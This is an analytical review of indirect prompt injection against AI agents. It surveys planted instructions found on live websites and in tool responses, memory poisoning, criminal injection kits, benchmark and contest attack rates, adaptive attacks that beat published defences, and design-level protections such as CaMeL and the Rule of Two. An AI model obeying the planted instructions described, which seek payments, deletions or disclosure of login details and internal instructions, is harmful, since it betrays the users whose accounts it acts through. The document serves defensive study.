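In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* described twelve cases from live websites. Hidden text on one site was meant to make agents send $5,000 to an online payment account. Other cases were attempts to make agents buy running shoes, delete a database, praise a spa or rate a job candidate highly.

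The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for military-style glasses. Its page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported attack of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in real use.

In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rated severity by the instructions in the text, not by their effects. It therefore rated attempts to destroy data as critical even when the writer may mainly have wanted to keep AI systems away. For example, one page with destructive commands also included an instruction for AI systems to stop collecting its content.

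A larger study suggests that this motive is common. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. After excluding pages that only discussed prompt injection, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The table shows who planted them.

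| Who planted the text | Injections | Pages | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| People who supply content, such as job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Operators planted about four-fifths of the injections on their own sites. A further search of two catalogues of internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Of these, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect content, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Much of this text seems intended to disrupt unwanted automated visitors, though it could also disrupt an agent working for an ordinary user.

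Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models complied in at most 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved more of the page's structure. These trials didn't test whether an agent with a payment account would send money.

The search method limits what the study shows about attackers' skill. Nearly all the injections (99%) openly tried to override the model's task, but the researchers had searched for phrases that do this. Their search would have missed a false statement about how a user likes invoices handled. Dash and colleagues found that filters are also worst at catching such plausible statements, so the count may leave out the subtlest attacks.

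Google studied a repository that takes in 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had since found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

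### The TrapDoor packages

TrapDoor was a real criminal campaign, but it is weaker evidence of prompt injection than it may seem. In May 2026, attackers published more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, to three public collections of ready-made code that programmers download. The packages targeted developers working on cryptocurrency and AI, according to the security company Socket, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). They were designed to steal cryptocurrency wallets, cloud credentials and other secrets, and some checked whether stolen access tokens for Amazon's cloud and GitHub worked.

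None of that theft requires an AI agent to make a mistake, because once a developer runs a malicious package, its code can use the developer's access directly. The code can also add a false rule to a coding agent's instruction files, and that rule may remain after the package is removed.

An edit like this would show that attackers see instruction files as a useful place to plant commands. It wouldn't show that an agent had mistaken a stranger's text for its user's wishes and saved it, because ordinary malware would have written the rule. Checking packages before installation might stop the malware from editing the file, but a better filter on what the agent reads would not.

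### Injection tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. The original source is *Notes from Underground*, a post by the email security company Proofpoint based on what it saw on closed criminal forums. Sellers there offered tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month.

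The calendar tool shows why agents interest these sellers. Some calendars add invitations before the recipient accepts them. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings might then read the hidden instructions, even if the user never opened the invitation.

Proofpoint described the techniques as "still experimental". It doubted that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It had not seen criminals regularly send emails with hidden instructions, and speculated that they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

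An advertisement on a criminal forum shows that the seller expects buyers, but it doesn't show that the product works. Proofpoint's report of little actual use deserves some weight because the company's business is inspecting email and it has a commercial interest in finding new threats there.

### Reports from September to December 2026

A case from early December stands out because the company responsible, Alibaba Cloud, admitted it. A developer in China was using an AI agent with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some ordinary requests began to return instructions for the agent instead of the usual answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to provide the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions.

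Alibaba Cloud described the responses as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said it would use the information only for security and promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but that doesn't explain why the developer could trigger the response with a single request.

The attempt was admitted, but no theft has been confirmed. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The developer's checks suggested that the instructions came from Alibaba's own service. The case shows that a tool's results can contain planted instructions even when the tool is genuine and the connection is secure.

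Other incidents from these months had victims, but the agents belonged to the attackers. In September, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) covered what Spain's data protection agency called the country's first data breach of this kind. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) described an attacking agent that Perplexity blocked, as well as related attacks that obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

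CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of a marked rise in attacks since September. That warning was also about attackers who use agents. Such attacks aren't evidence of prompt injection, because the agents were doing what their operators wanted.

None of these reports identifies a victim whose own agent obeyed a planted instruction. That doesn't mean there have been none.

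### Memory, tools and sub-agents

Microsoft's study provides clear evidence of real attempts at memory poisoning. The evidence that a poisoned memory later changes an assistant's behaviour still comes from experiments and demonstrations.

The evidence of attempts to misuse tools is more varied. Unit 42 found text on live pages meant to trigger payments and deletions, and Alibaba Cloud's responses contained requests for agents to send out information. But the publicly described complete thefts, such as EchoLeak and ReLeak, were researchers' tests.

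The evidence that prompt injection can spread between agents comes from demonstrations. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (October 2026) summarises one by Zenity Labs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for companies' AI agents. An injection into one publicly accessible agent let the researchers reach every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, read private conversations and alter the agents' long-term memories.

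The attack in that case could reach other agents because the first agent disclosed its temporary credentials, and Amazon's default permissions allowed anyone holding them to read and change the other agents. It did not rely on one agent passing instructions to another. Narrower permissions would have contained the attack even if the first agent still obeyed the injection.

A lack of planted text aimed at sub-agents is only weak evidence that sub-agents are safe in practice. An orchestrator may pick up a payload that wasn't written for sub-agents and pass it to them in its briefs. A search of the web would find only the page the payload came from, not whether it reached a sub-agent.

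### Why victims may go uncounted

A hijacked agent uses its owner's accounts and permissions, so if the invoice agent sends copies to a stranger, the mail server records an ordinary email from the user's account. To recognise the attack, someone has to ask why the agent sent the email and still have the text that influenced it. By then, the harness may have replaced that text with a summary, or the attacker may have taken down the page.

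Memory makes the connection harder to find. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that weeks may pass before an agent acts on a planted fact. Microsoft published searches that help companies find employees who clicked on the promotional links, but these searches cover at most 30 days of data and don't show what the assistant saved.

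Some victims may never suspect a loss. A person who buys accounting software on a poisoned assistant's advice may be happy with it, and has no easy way to know what the assistant would otherwise have recommended. In other cases, someone other than the victim has the best evidence. Alibaba Cloud could check whether any agent sent it the information it asked for, but hasn't said whether one did. In an attack like ShadowLeak, the data leaves from the AI provider's computers, so the victim's own records may show nothing.

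These gaps make the number of victims hard to estimate, but they don't justify assuming that many are undetected. Most of the text researchers have found is crude, much of it comes from site owners who dislike scrapers, and Proofpoint has seen little use of injection in email. Large-scale theft of money would also probably be discovered, since people notice missing payments. Quiet leaks and biased advice are more likely to go unnoticed.

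## How often do current models obey injected instructions, and what lowers the rate?

Researchers and AI companies run tests to measure how often agents obey planted text. Incident reports can't show the rate, because nobody counts the attempts that fail. Most tests cover a single session, in which the agent comes across the attacker's text while doing an ordinary task and either obeys it or doesn't. In several 2026 tests, the best models obeyed in a few percent of cases or fewer. Attackers succeed much more often when they can try many times or revise the attack to get around a particular defence.

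### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, set the pattern for many later tests. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. It combines 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attacker goals, such as moving money to the attacker's account, to produce 629 test cases. In each case, the data the agent must read for the user's task includes planted text that serves the attacker's goal. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money went to the attacker.

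AgentDojo reports three rates:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

The last rate means little without the other two. For example, an invoice agent that refused to open attachments would never obey an injected instruction in one, but it also couldn't file any invoices.

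In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 69% of the user tasks without an attack, and the main attack succeeded in about 58% of cases. Putting markers around outside text reduced the attack's success rate to about 42% without lowering task completion. A detector that scanned tool results reduced the success rate to about 8%, but it also withheld a lot of harmless text, so task completion without an attack fell to about 41%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these rates don't describe current models. Any defence that blocks what an agent reads still trades some useful work for safety.

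AgentDojo checks for harm only within the session that contains the attack, so it can't detect a false memory that takes effect in a later session. Dash and colleagues built MPBench partly because of this limitation. AgentDojo has also become less informative as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal much about remaining weaknesses.

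### Results from the developers

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's account of the model's tests) breaks down injection success rates by type of work and number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report of the figures, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

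The same model could therefore seem immune or very easy to hijack, depending on the test. A coding agent mostly reads files and command output, while an agent that uses a screen has to interpret whatever a web page displays. A company planning to use an agent for browsing can't learn much from its score on a coding test.

Anthropic later ran a coding test with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the attack. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the June system card for Claude Fable 5, these attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts in each scenario. Adaptive attacks are harder to resist, so the rise from Opus 4.6's 0% doesn't show that newer models got worse.

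OpenAI separates direct from indirect injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported the company's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often (2.87% versus 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the previous generation also had a low failure rate for attacks in the chat and a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content.

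The gap makes sense. In a direct attack, a user's message conflicts with the developer's instructions, and the model can learn a fairly simple rule about which has priority. In an indirect attack, the planted text is in a document the user has asked the agent to work with. The agent has to use the supplier's amounts and due dates but ignore the supplier's instructions about who should receive copies.

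Both companies have released newer models since these tests, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The newer models may resist injections better, but the older rates don't show whether they do. How a model compares with related models can also depend on the task. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, got the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. But its resistance in coding and computer use fell between that of two earlier Anthropic models.

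### Results from public contests

A company that tests its own model chooses the attacks, the scenarios and what counts as a failure. In public contests, outsiders choose the attacks and have a financial reason to find new ones. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks on models from leading AI companies. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking.

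Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for a contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people made about 5.7 million attempts to break 24 models. Of these attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan's contests also include jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules, so these rates don't measure injection alone. Contestants also differed widely in skill. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever broke a model, but those who did averaged 133 successes each. The rate per attempt therefore understates the danger from a determined expert.

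### What happens over many attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table applies the formula to some of the rates above.

| Chance per attempt | Example | Chance over 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
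|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Hardest model in the November contest | 26% | 231 |
| 1% | Illustration | 63% | 69 |
| 2.87% | GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | 95% | 24 |
| 11.4% | Easiest model in the November contest | Over 99.99% | 6 |

An attacker can also spread attempts across many people. Someone who sends one malicious email to each of 100,000 users of an agent with a 1% failure rate can expect about 1,000 successes, though each user faces only a 1% risk. A failure rate that would be excellent for one person may therefore be poor for a product with millions of users.

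Real attempts are seldom independent, however. If Opus 4.6's 17.8% applied independently to every attempt, an attacker would have a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts. In Anthropic's test, reaching almost that rate took 200. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts soon succeeded in the easy ones and rarely in the rest. The formula can therefore overstate the risk when an attacker repeats similar attempts against the same target.

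It can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Someone who can see why an attempt failed may raise p with each revision. An attacker with an account on the same service can practise in private, but one who emails a stranger's agent may never find out what the agent did, and the stranger may block the sender after the first suspicious message.

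A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Digital Applied's 0.41% for Fable 5, for example, could be the share of individual attempts that succeeded, or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts. Under the first reading, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, so the model is far safer if the second is correct.

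### Training a model to ignore planted text

Developers can train a model on examples in which a tool result contains a planted instruction, and reward it for finishing the user's task without obeying it. The model learns to follow instructions from the developer and the user but not from a web page. This training happens once, before release, and protects everyone who uses the model without requiring any work from them.

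A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to recognise those attacks but miss a new kind. Developers therefore have people or programs search for new attacks and add them to the training. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) described one such round, in which OpenAI's internal tests found a new class of attacks on its browser agent, Atlas, and the company released a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI also warned that prompt injection was unlikely to go away soon.

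OpenAI later automated more of its search for weaknesses by training a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. The training used self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI did this because it believed its existing methods could not keep pace with its models. A trained attacker can make far more attempts than a team of people and can try new approaches when the defender learns to resist an old one.

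Resistance seems to be improving. Fable 5's rate in the coding test was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.6, which was the hardest model to attack in the memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues. But a new model differs from the old one in many ways, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gain came from training against injections.

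A model can also learn to be too cautious. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. An agent that became too suspicious of documents might similarly ignore a landlord's reasonable request to use a new form. A low attack success rate should therefore be reported with a measure of useful work, as in AgentDojo.

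### Marking outside text as untrusted

A developer who can't retrain the model can still change its input. The simplest method is to put markers around each tool result and tell the model to treat anything between them as information, not instructions. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed stronger versions, called spotlighting, which alter the outside text throughout so that the model can recognize it at any point. They reported that this cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2% in their experiments.

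In AgentDojo, marking only the beginning and end of the text lowered the rate much less, from 58% to 42%. In a long document, the planted line may be thousands of words away from those markers, and an attacker may imitate the end marker. Altering the whole text avoids both problems, but the model has to be capable enough to understand the altered text.

Marking text with its source takes little effort and can be combined with any other defence, but the model still has to decide how to treat the text. The marker doesn't show whether the text is true. For example, telling an agent to ignore instructions in a supplier's invoice wouldn't stop it from accepting a false account number, because the user wants it to take bank details from the invoice.

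Markers can also disappear during compaction, before the harm happens.

MPBench can't show how much such labels protect an agent's memory, because Dash and colleagues used them in the email, Slack and web tasks but didn't run the same cases without the labels.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a related defence called prompt hardening, which adds a warning about planted text to the system prompt. They used an automated search to find effective wording. The hardened prompt protected some models, and with it Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false memories. Without a defence, attacks had planted up to 95%. Prompt hardening doesn't require retraining the model, so any developer could add the warning in an afternoon once the wording was known. But the 6.2% was measured against an attack that had not been adapted to the new wording.

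### Detecting attacks in the input

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that inspects incoming text before the agent reads it. If it finds a likely injection, the harness can block the text, remove the suspicious part or ask a person. An agent can't obey an instruction that never reaches it, so a detector can protect even a weak model.

The table gives overall results for the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, three of which they also adapted to memory attacks. (PromptArmor here is a detector from a research paper, not the security company of that name.)

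| Detector | Poisoned texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Caught after adaptation | Flagged after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 61.60% | 2.67% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 61.00% | 8.67% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 47.67% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | Not tested | Not tested |

Adaptation helped CommandSans a lot, mostly by eliminating false alarms, but made PromptArmor slightly worse on both measures. Dash and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty is structural, because PromptArmor uses a fairly large model (70 billion parameters) and still didn't improve with more relevant guidance.

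PromptArmor catches far fewer weak-signal texts, which resemble ordinary content, than strong-signal ones, so its 67.67% also depends on the mixture of attacks. The figure fits a test set in which 60% of the attacks had strong signals:

0.6 × 84.44% + 0.4 × 42.50% = 67.66%

An attacker who knows that a detector is present has no reason to keep to that mixture. Using only weak-signal texts would bring the catch rate down to 42.5%, without any special knowledge of how the detector works. If each such text had an independent 57.5% chance of getting past, an attacker who sent three different ones would have a 92% chance of getting at least one to the agent. (The agent might still ignore it.)

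A detector also has to run early enough to prevent the harm. Checking what an external memory manager receives could keep a false memory from being saved, but it couldn't prevent anything the assistant had already done after reading the attacker's text.

Developers can also inspect the model instead of the text, using an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe could help when a model detects an attack but doesn't report it, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in the memory experiments. The probe might pick up that detection and alert the harness. It would be less likely to help with a plausible false fact that gives no sign of being false, and building one requires access to the model's internals.

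### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because a busy agent reads far more harmless documents than poisoned ones. Suppose a company's agents process a million documents, 100 of which contain an attack, and PromptArmor performs as it did in Dash and colleagues' test.

- It catches 0.6767 × 100, or about 68, of the poisoned documents and misses 32.
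- It flags 0.01 × 999,900, or about 10,000, of the harmless ones.

Only 68 of the roughly 10,070 flagged documents contain an attack, or about one in 148. A person who spent a minute on each document would need 168 hours, and might well stop reading carefully after dozens of false alarms in a row. Having the harness block every flagged document automatically would avoid the review, but the agents would lose 10,000 legitimate invoices, emails and web pages.

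In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here r is the catch rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of documents that are poisoned. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so reducing f helps more than increasing r. PIGuard would catch 38 of the 100 attacks and raise about 3,300 false alarms, so one alarm in 87 would be genuine. The adapted PromptArmor would catch about 62 but raise almost 27,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 430 would be genuine.

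The base rate in this example is a guess. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in about eight of every million web pages they searched, though they searched only for known phrases. At that rate, genuine alarms would be far rarer still. The base rate might be much higher in the inbox of a company that someone is targeting.

The false alarm rate is uncertain too. All the rates for PromptArmor and PIGuard are consistent with a sample of 300 harmless texts. If so, PromptArmor's 1% represents three false alarms. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, or 2,000 to 30,000 false alarms per million documents. A company would have to measure the rate on its own documents before relying on it.

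A detector is easier to justify when it inspects less text. If the harness scanned only text about to enter long-term memory, or text the agent read just before trying to send something to a new address, the same 1% rate would cause far fewer interruptions. The harness would also block less, because it could hold a single memory or email instead of a whole document.

### Attacks revised to beat a defence

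Researchers often test a proposed defence on existing attacks, but a real attacker may study the defence first. Attacks revised with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks, and they usually succeed much more often.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used both automated searches and people to find attacks suited to each defence, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

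The 12 defences included all three approaches described above. Spotlighting and other prompt-based defences failed, as did specially trained models and several detectors. PIGuard held up better than most, but the automated attacks still succeeded against it about 71% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants together defeated every defence they faced.

These rates may not apply to ordinary use. The automated searches made many attempts and received feedback on each one, which an attacker who sends one email to a stranger can't do. Most of the planted text that researchers have found on live websites is also crude, and even a modest detector would catch some of it. A defence that fails against a patient expert can still protect people from other attackers. But many defences are publicly available, so an attacker can install a copy and test attacks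 on it as often as the researchers did.

In the memory experiments, the share of false memories that Kimi K2.6 stored also rose, from 6.2% to 64.6%, when Pulipaka and colleagues revised their attack to overcome the hardened prompt. The hardened prompt may still have helped, since attacks reached 95% without a defence. However, the 6.2% result alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the defences they tried as brittle across models and under adaptive attack.

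Developers now use adaptive attackers themselves. Anthropic's coding test for Fable 5 used adaptive attacks, and GPT-Red changes its attacks as the defending model improves. This addresses the main complaint of Nasr and colleagues, that a fixed set of old attacks can't establish that a defence works. But it doesn't fully settle whether a defence works, because a company's own attacker may share the blind spots of the model it helps to train. Outside contests and benchmarks provide a separate check.

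*FrontierBreach*, a recent benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor bases the attacks on ones it has found in real products, and describes the benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a model from November 2026. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from showing that they work. But one reproducible success is enough to prove that a model with a perfect score on other benchmarks isn't immune. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

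## Can a system limit the harm when an agent obeys an injection?

Training and detectors lower the chance that an agent obeys planted text, but nobody has brought it to zero. A designer can therefore assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what it can do. Ordinary software around the model enforces these restrictions, so more persuasive wording doesn't weaken them. They also block some of the work the user wanted done.

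### A plan made before the agent reads anything

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a leading design of this kind from Google DeepMind. CaMeL builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. One can use tools but never receives untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools.

With CaMeL, filing the month's invoices would go roughly like this:

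1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of each tool, but no emails or attachments.
2. It writes a short Python program that searches the inbox, finds the supplier's name on each invoice and saves the file in that supplier's folder.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the results of each tool call in the program's variables and doesn't show them to the planning model.
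4. When the program needs the meaning of a document, such as the supplier's name, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model. That model returns the name as a value for the program to use.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against the developer's security policies.

In step 4, the quarantined model reads the false line about sending copies. The line might make it return the wrong supplier name, but it can't cause an email to be sent, because the program has no step that sends email and the quarantined model can't add steps. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. A document can still influence which branch of the program runs, for instance if the program puts overdue invoices in a separate folder, but every branch was in the plan before the agent opened the document.

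Fixing the agent's plan in advance is enough to stop many attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) classified the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests and found that in 97 of them, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

### Labels on data

In the other 47 combinations, the plan could already contain the step the attacker needs. Suppose the user also wants the agent to email the month's total to an accountant, whose address is in a shared document. The program now has to send an email, and anyone who can edit the document can change the address.

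CaMeL deals with this through information-flow control, a method that attaches a label to each piece of data and tracks the labels as the data moves through a program. The label records where the data came from and who may receive it. When the program combines two values, the result gets the restrictions of both:

L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ⊔ L(y)

Here L is the label of a value, f is any operation on x and y, and ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as the labels of both x and y. If x is the user's private total and y is an address from an outside document, an email that uses both is private and depends on an untrusted source. If a policy forbids the email tool from sending private data to anyone without permission to read it, the interpreter refuses the call, even though the plan included sending an email.

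Debenedetti and colleagues report in the latest version of their paper that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Cai and colleagues cite CaMeL's score from the first version, which was 67%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL controls which steps can run and where data can go, but it doesn't check whether the data is true. If an invoice has a false due date, the program will use it.

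A fixed plan also helps little if the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. One banking task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on this task, the planning model wrote a program that could call any of the tools if the file's instructions called for it. With the policy checks switched off, two attacks succeeded this way.

The researchers also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. If a secret causes the program to skip a change to a variable, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret, but CaMeL doesn't label it as secret. CaMeL also doesn't track the code that reruns a failed program, so each blocked attempt can leak a yes-or-no answer. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover these gaps, though it is unclear how easily someone could use them by planting text in an invoice, since the planning model writes the program.

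*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL also has no general way to state rules about a whole run. For example, a developer can restrict each email but can't easily require the agent to eventually file every invoice.

### Later systems

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, to close the tracking gaps. It runs on a small programming language in which every value has a label. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that restricted data can't influence a result it isn't allowed to reach, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during a task.

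Many tasks need an exception to such strict rules. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent must give the payment tool an amount that came from an outsider. Randori's planning model can therefore mark specific data as acceptable for a specific use, which the researchers call endorsement. It must do this in the plan, before any document can influence the choice. Randori also tests each plan in a simulated environment to correct mistakes without bringing outside text into the planning.

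On the banking tasks, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Without an attack, it completed 65% to 75% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 67% to 71% with its policy checks off, but only 38% with them on. The completion rates come from 16 tasks run three times each, so the small differences between Randori and CaMeL without checks may be due to chance.

A defence is hard to measure when the model already ignores the attack. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested their system, ELBA, with four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. All four resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks without ELBA's policies. The researchers therefore made the models fail by having the software replace a sub-agent's task with the text it had read whenever it read a planted instruction.

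ELBA lets an agent use tools after it reads a stranger's text, but lowers the agent's privileges to match the source. In tests, its policies blocked all 735 injections for every model, whereas between 16% and 42% succeeded without them, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that software can contain a fooled model. It doesn't show that an ordinary developer would write equally good policies, since the researchers wrote these for a small set of known tools.

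### The Rule of Two

Few developers will rebuild an agent around a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives them a simpler test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

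The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property is broader, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta advises supervision by a person or another reliable check. The invoice agent has all three. Its developer could remove its exposure to untrusted input by accepting invoices only from trusted senders, or limit its ability to communicate by allowing emails only to approved recipients. Without access to private data, the agent would be useless for this job. An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening private files.

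Long-term memory complicates the rule. Meta treats a new session with a fresh context window as a new start. Suppose the invoice agent reads the bad invoice on Monday, when it can't send anything, and stores the false preference. On Tuesday it handles only trusted files and can send email. Each session appears to follow the rule, yet the stranger's text can still cause a leak. To prevent this, a developer has to treat memory as untrusted input unless the system records where each entry came from.

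Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other security practices. The rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as a false statement in an answer. Meta acknowledges that it is hard to apply to some background processes, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

### Controls on memory

With provenance, the harness would store the preference for sending copies together with its source, a supplier's attachment. The harness should record the source itself, because the model may repeat a false one given in the attachment.

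Dash and colleagues propose several uses for such records. A narrow write rule could allow the agent to save a preference only if the user stated it, which would exclude the supplier's line. The system could also quarantine entries from outside sources so that they don't influence the agent until confirmed. A filter on compaction could keep untrusted claims out of the summary. The researchers did not test these measures.

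Torres and colleagues did test a defence, AM-Sentry, on the office assistants they had attacked. It uses a language model to judge each candidate memory, followed by fixed rules that accept or reject it. They compared three policies:

- The loosest policy only asks the judge whether the information will be useful.
- The middle policy has the judge score the memory's source, reliability, type and usefulness.
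- The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects anything likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second judge then looks for signs that the memory manipulated the first one.

Part of the middle policy is a vulnerability score:

V = t × (1 − o)

Here t is the danger of the memory's type (1 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0 for a fact), and o is the trustworthiness of its source (1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email). The policy rejects a memory if V is 0.6 or more. If the judge treats the supplier's line as a preference from an untrusted email, V is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, low enough to pass. A plain false fact scores 0 whatever its source. Another score can still reject a memory that seems useless or unreliable, but a good forgery seems useful and reliable.

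The formula helps explain why the middle policy did little to keep out false memories. It admitted at least 70% of them with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 98% without a defence. The strictest policy admitted an average of about 15% across those two models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which performed poorly on the checklist.

AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the assistant retrieves them. It drops those that are irrelevant, contain instructions from an untrusted source or contradict trusted information. With this screen and the strictest policy, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in less than 12% of cases on average for the three stronger models, and in 20% for Llama. Without a defence, the average was about 60%.

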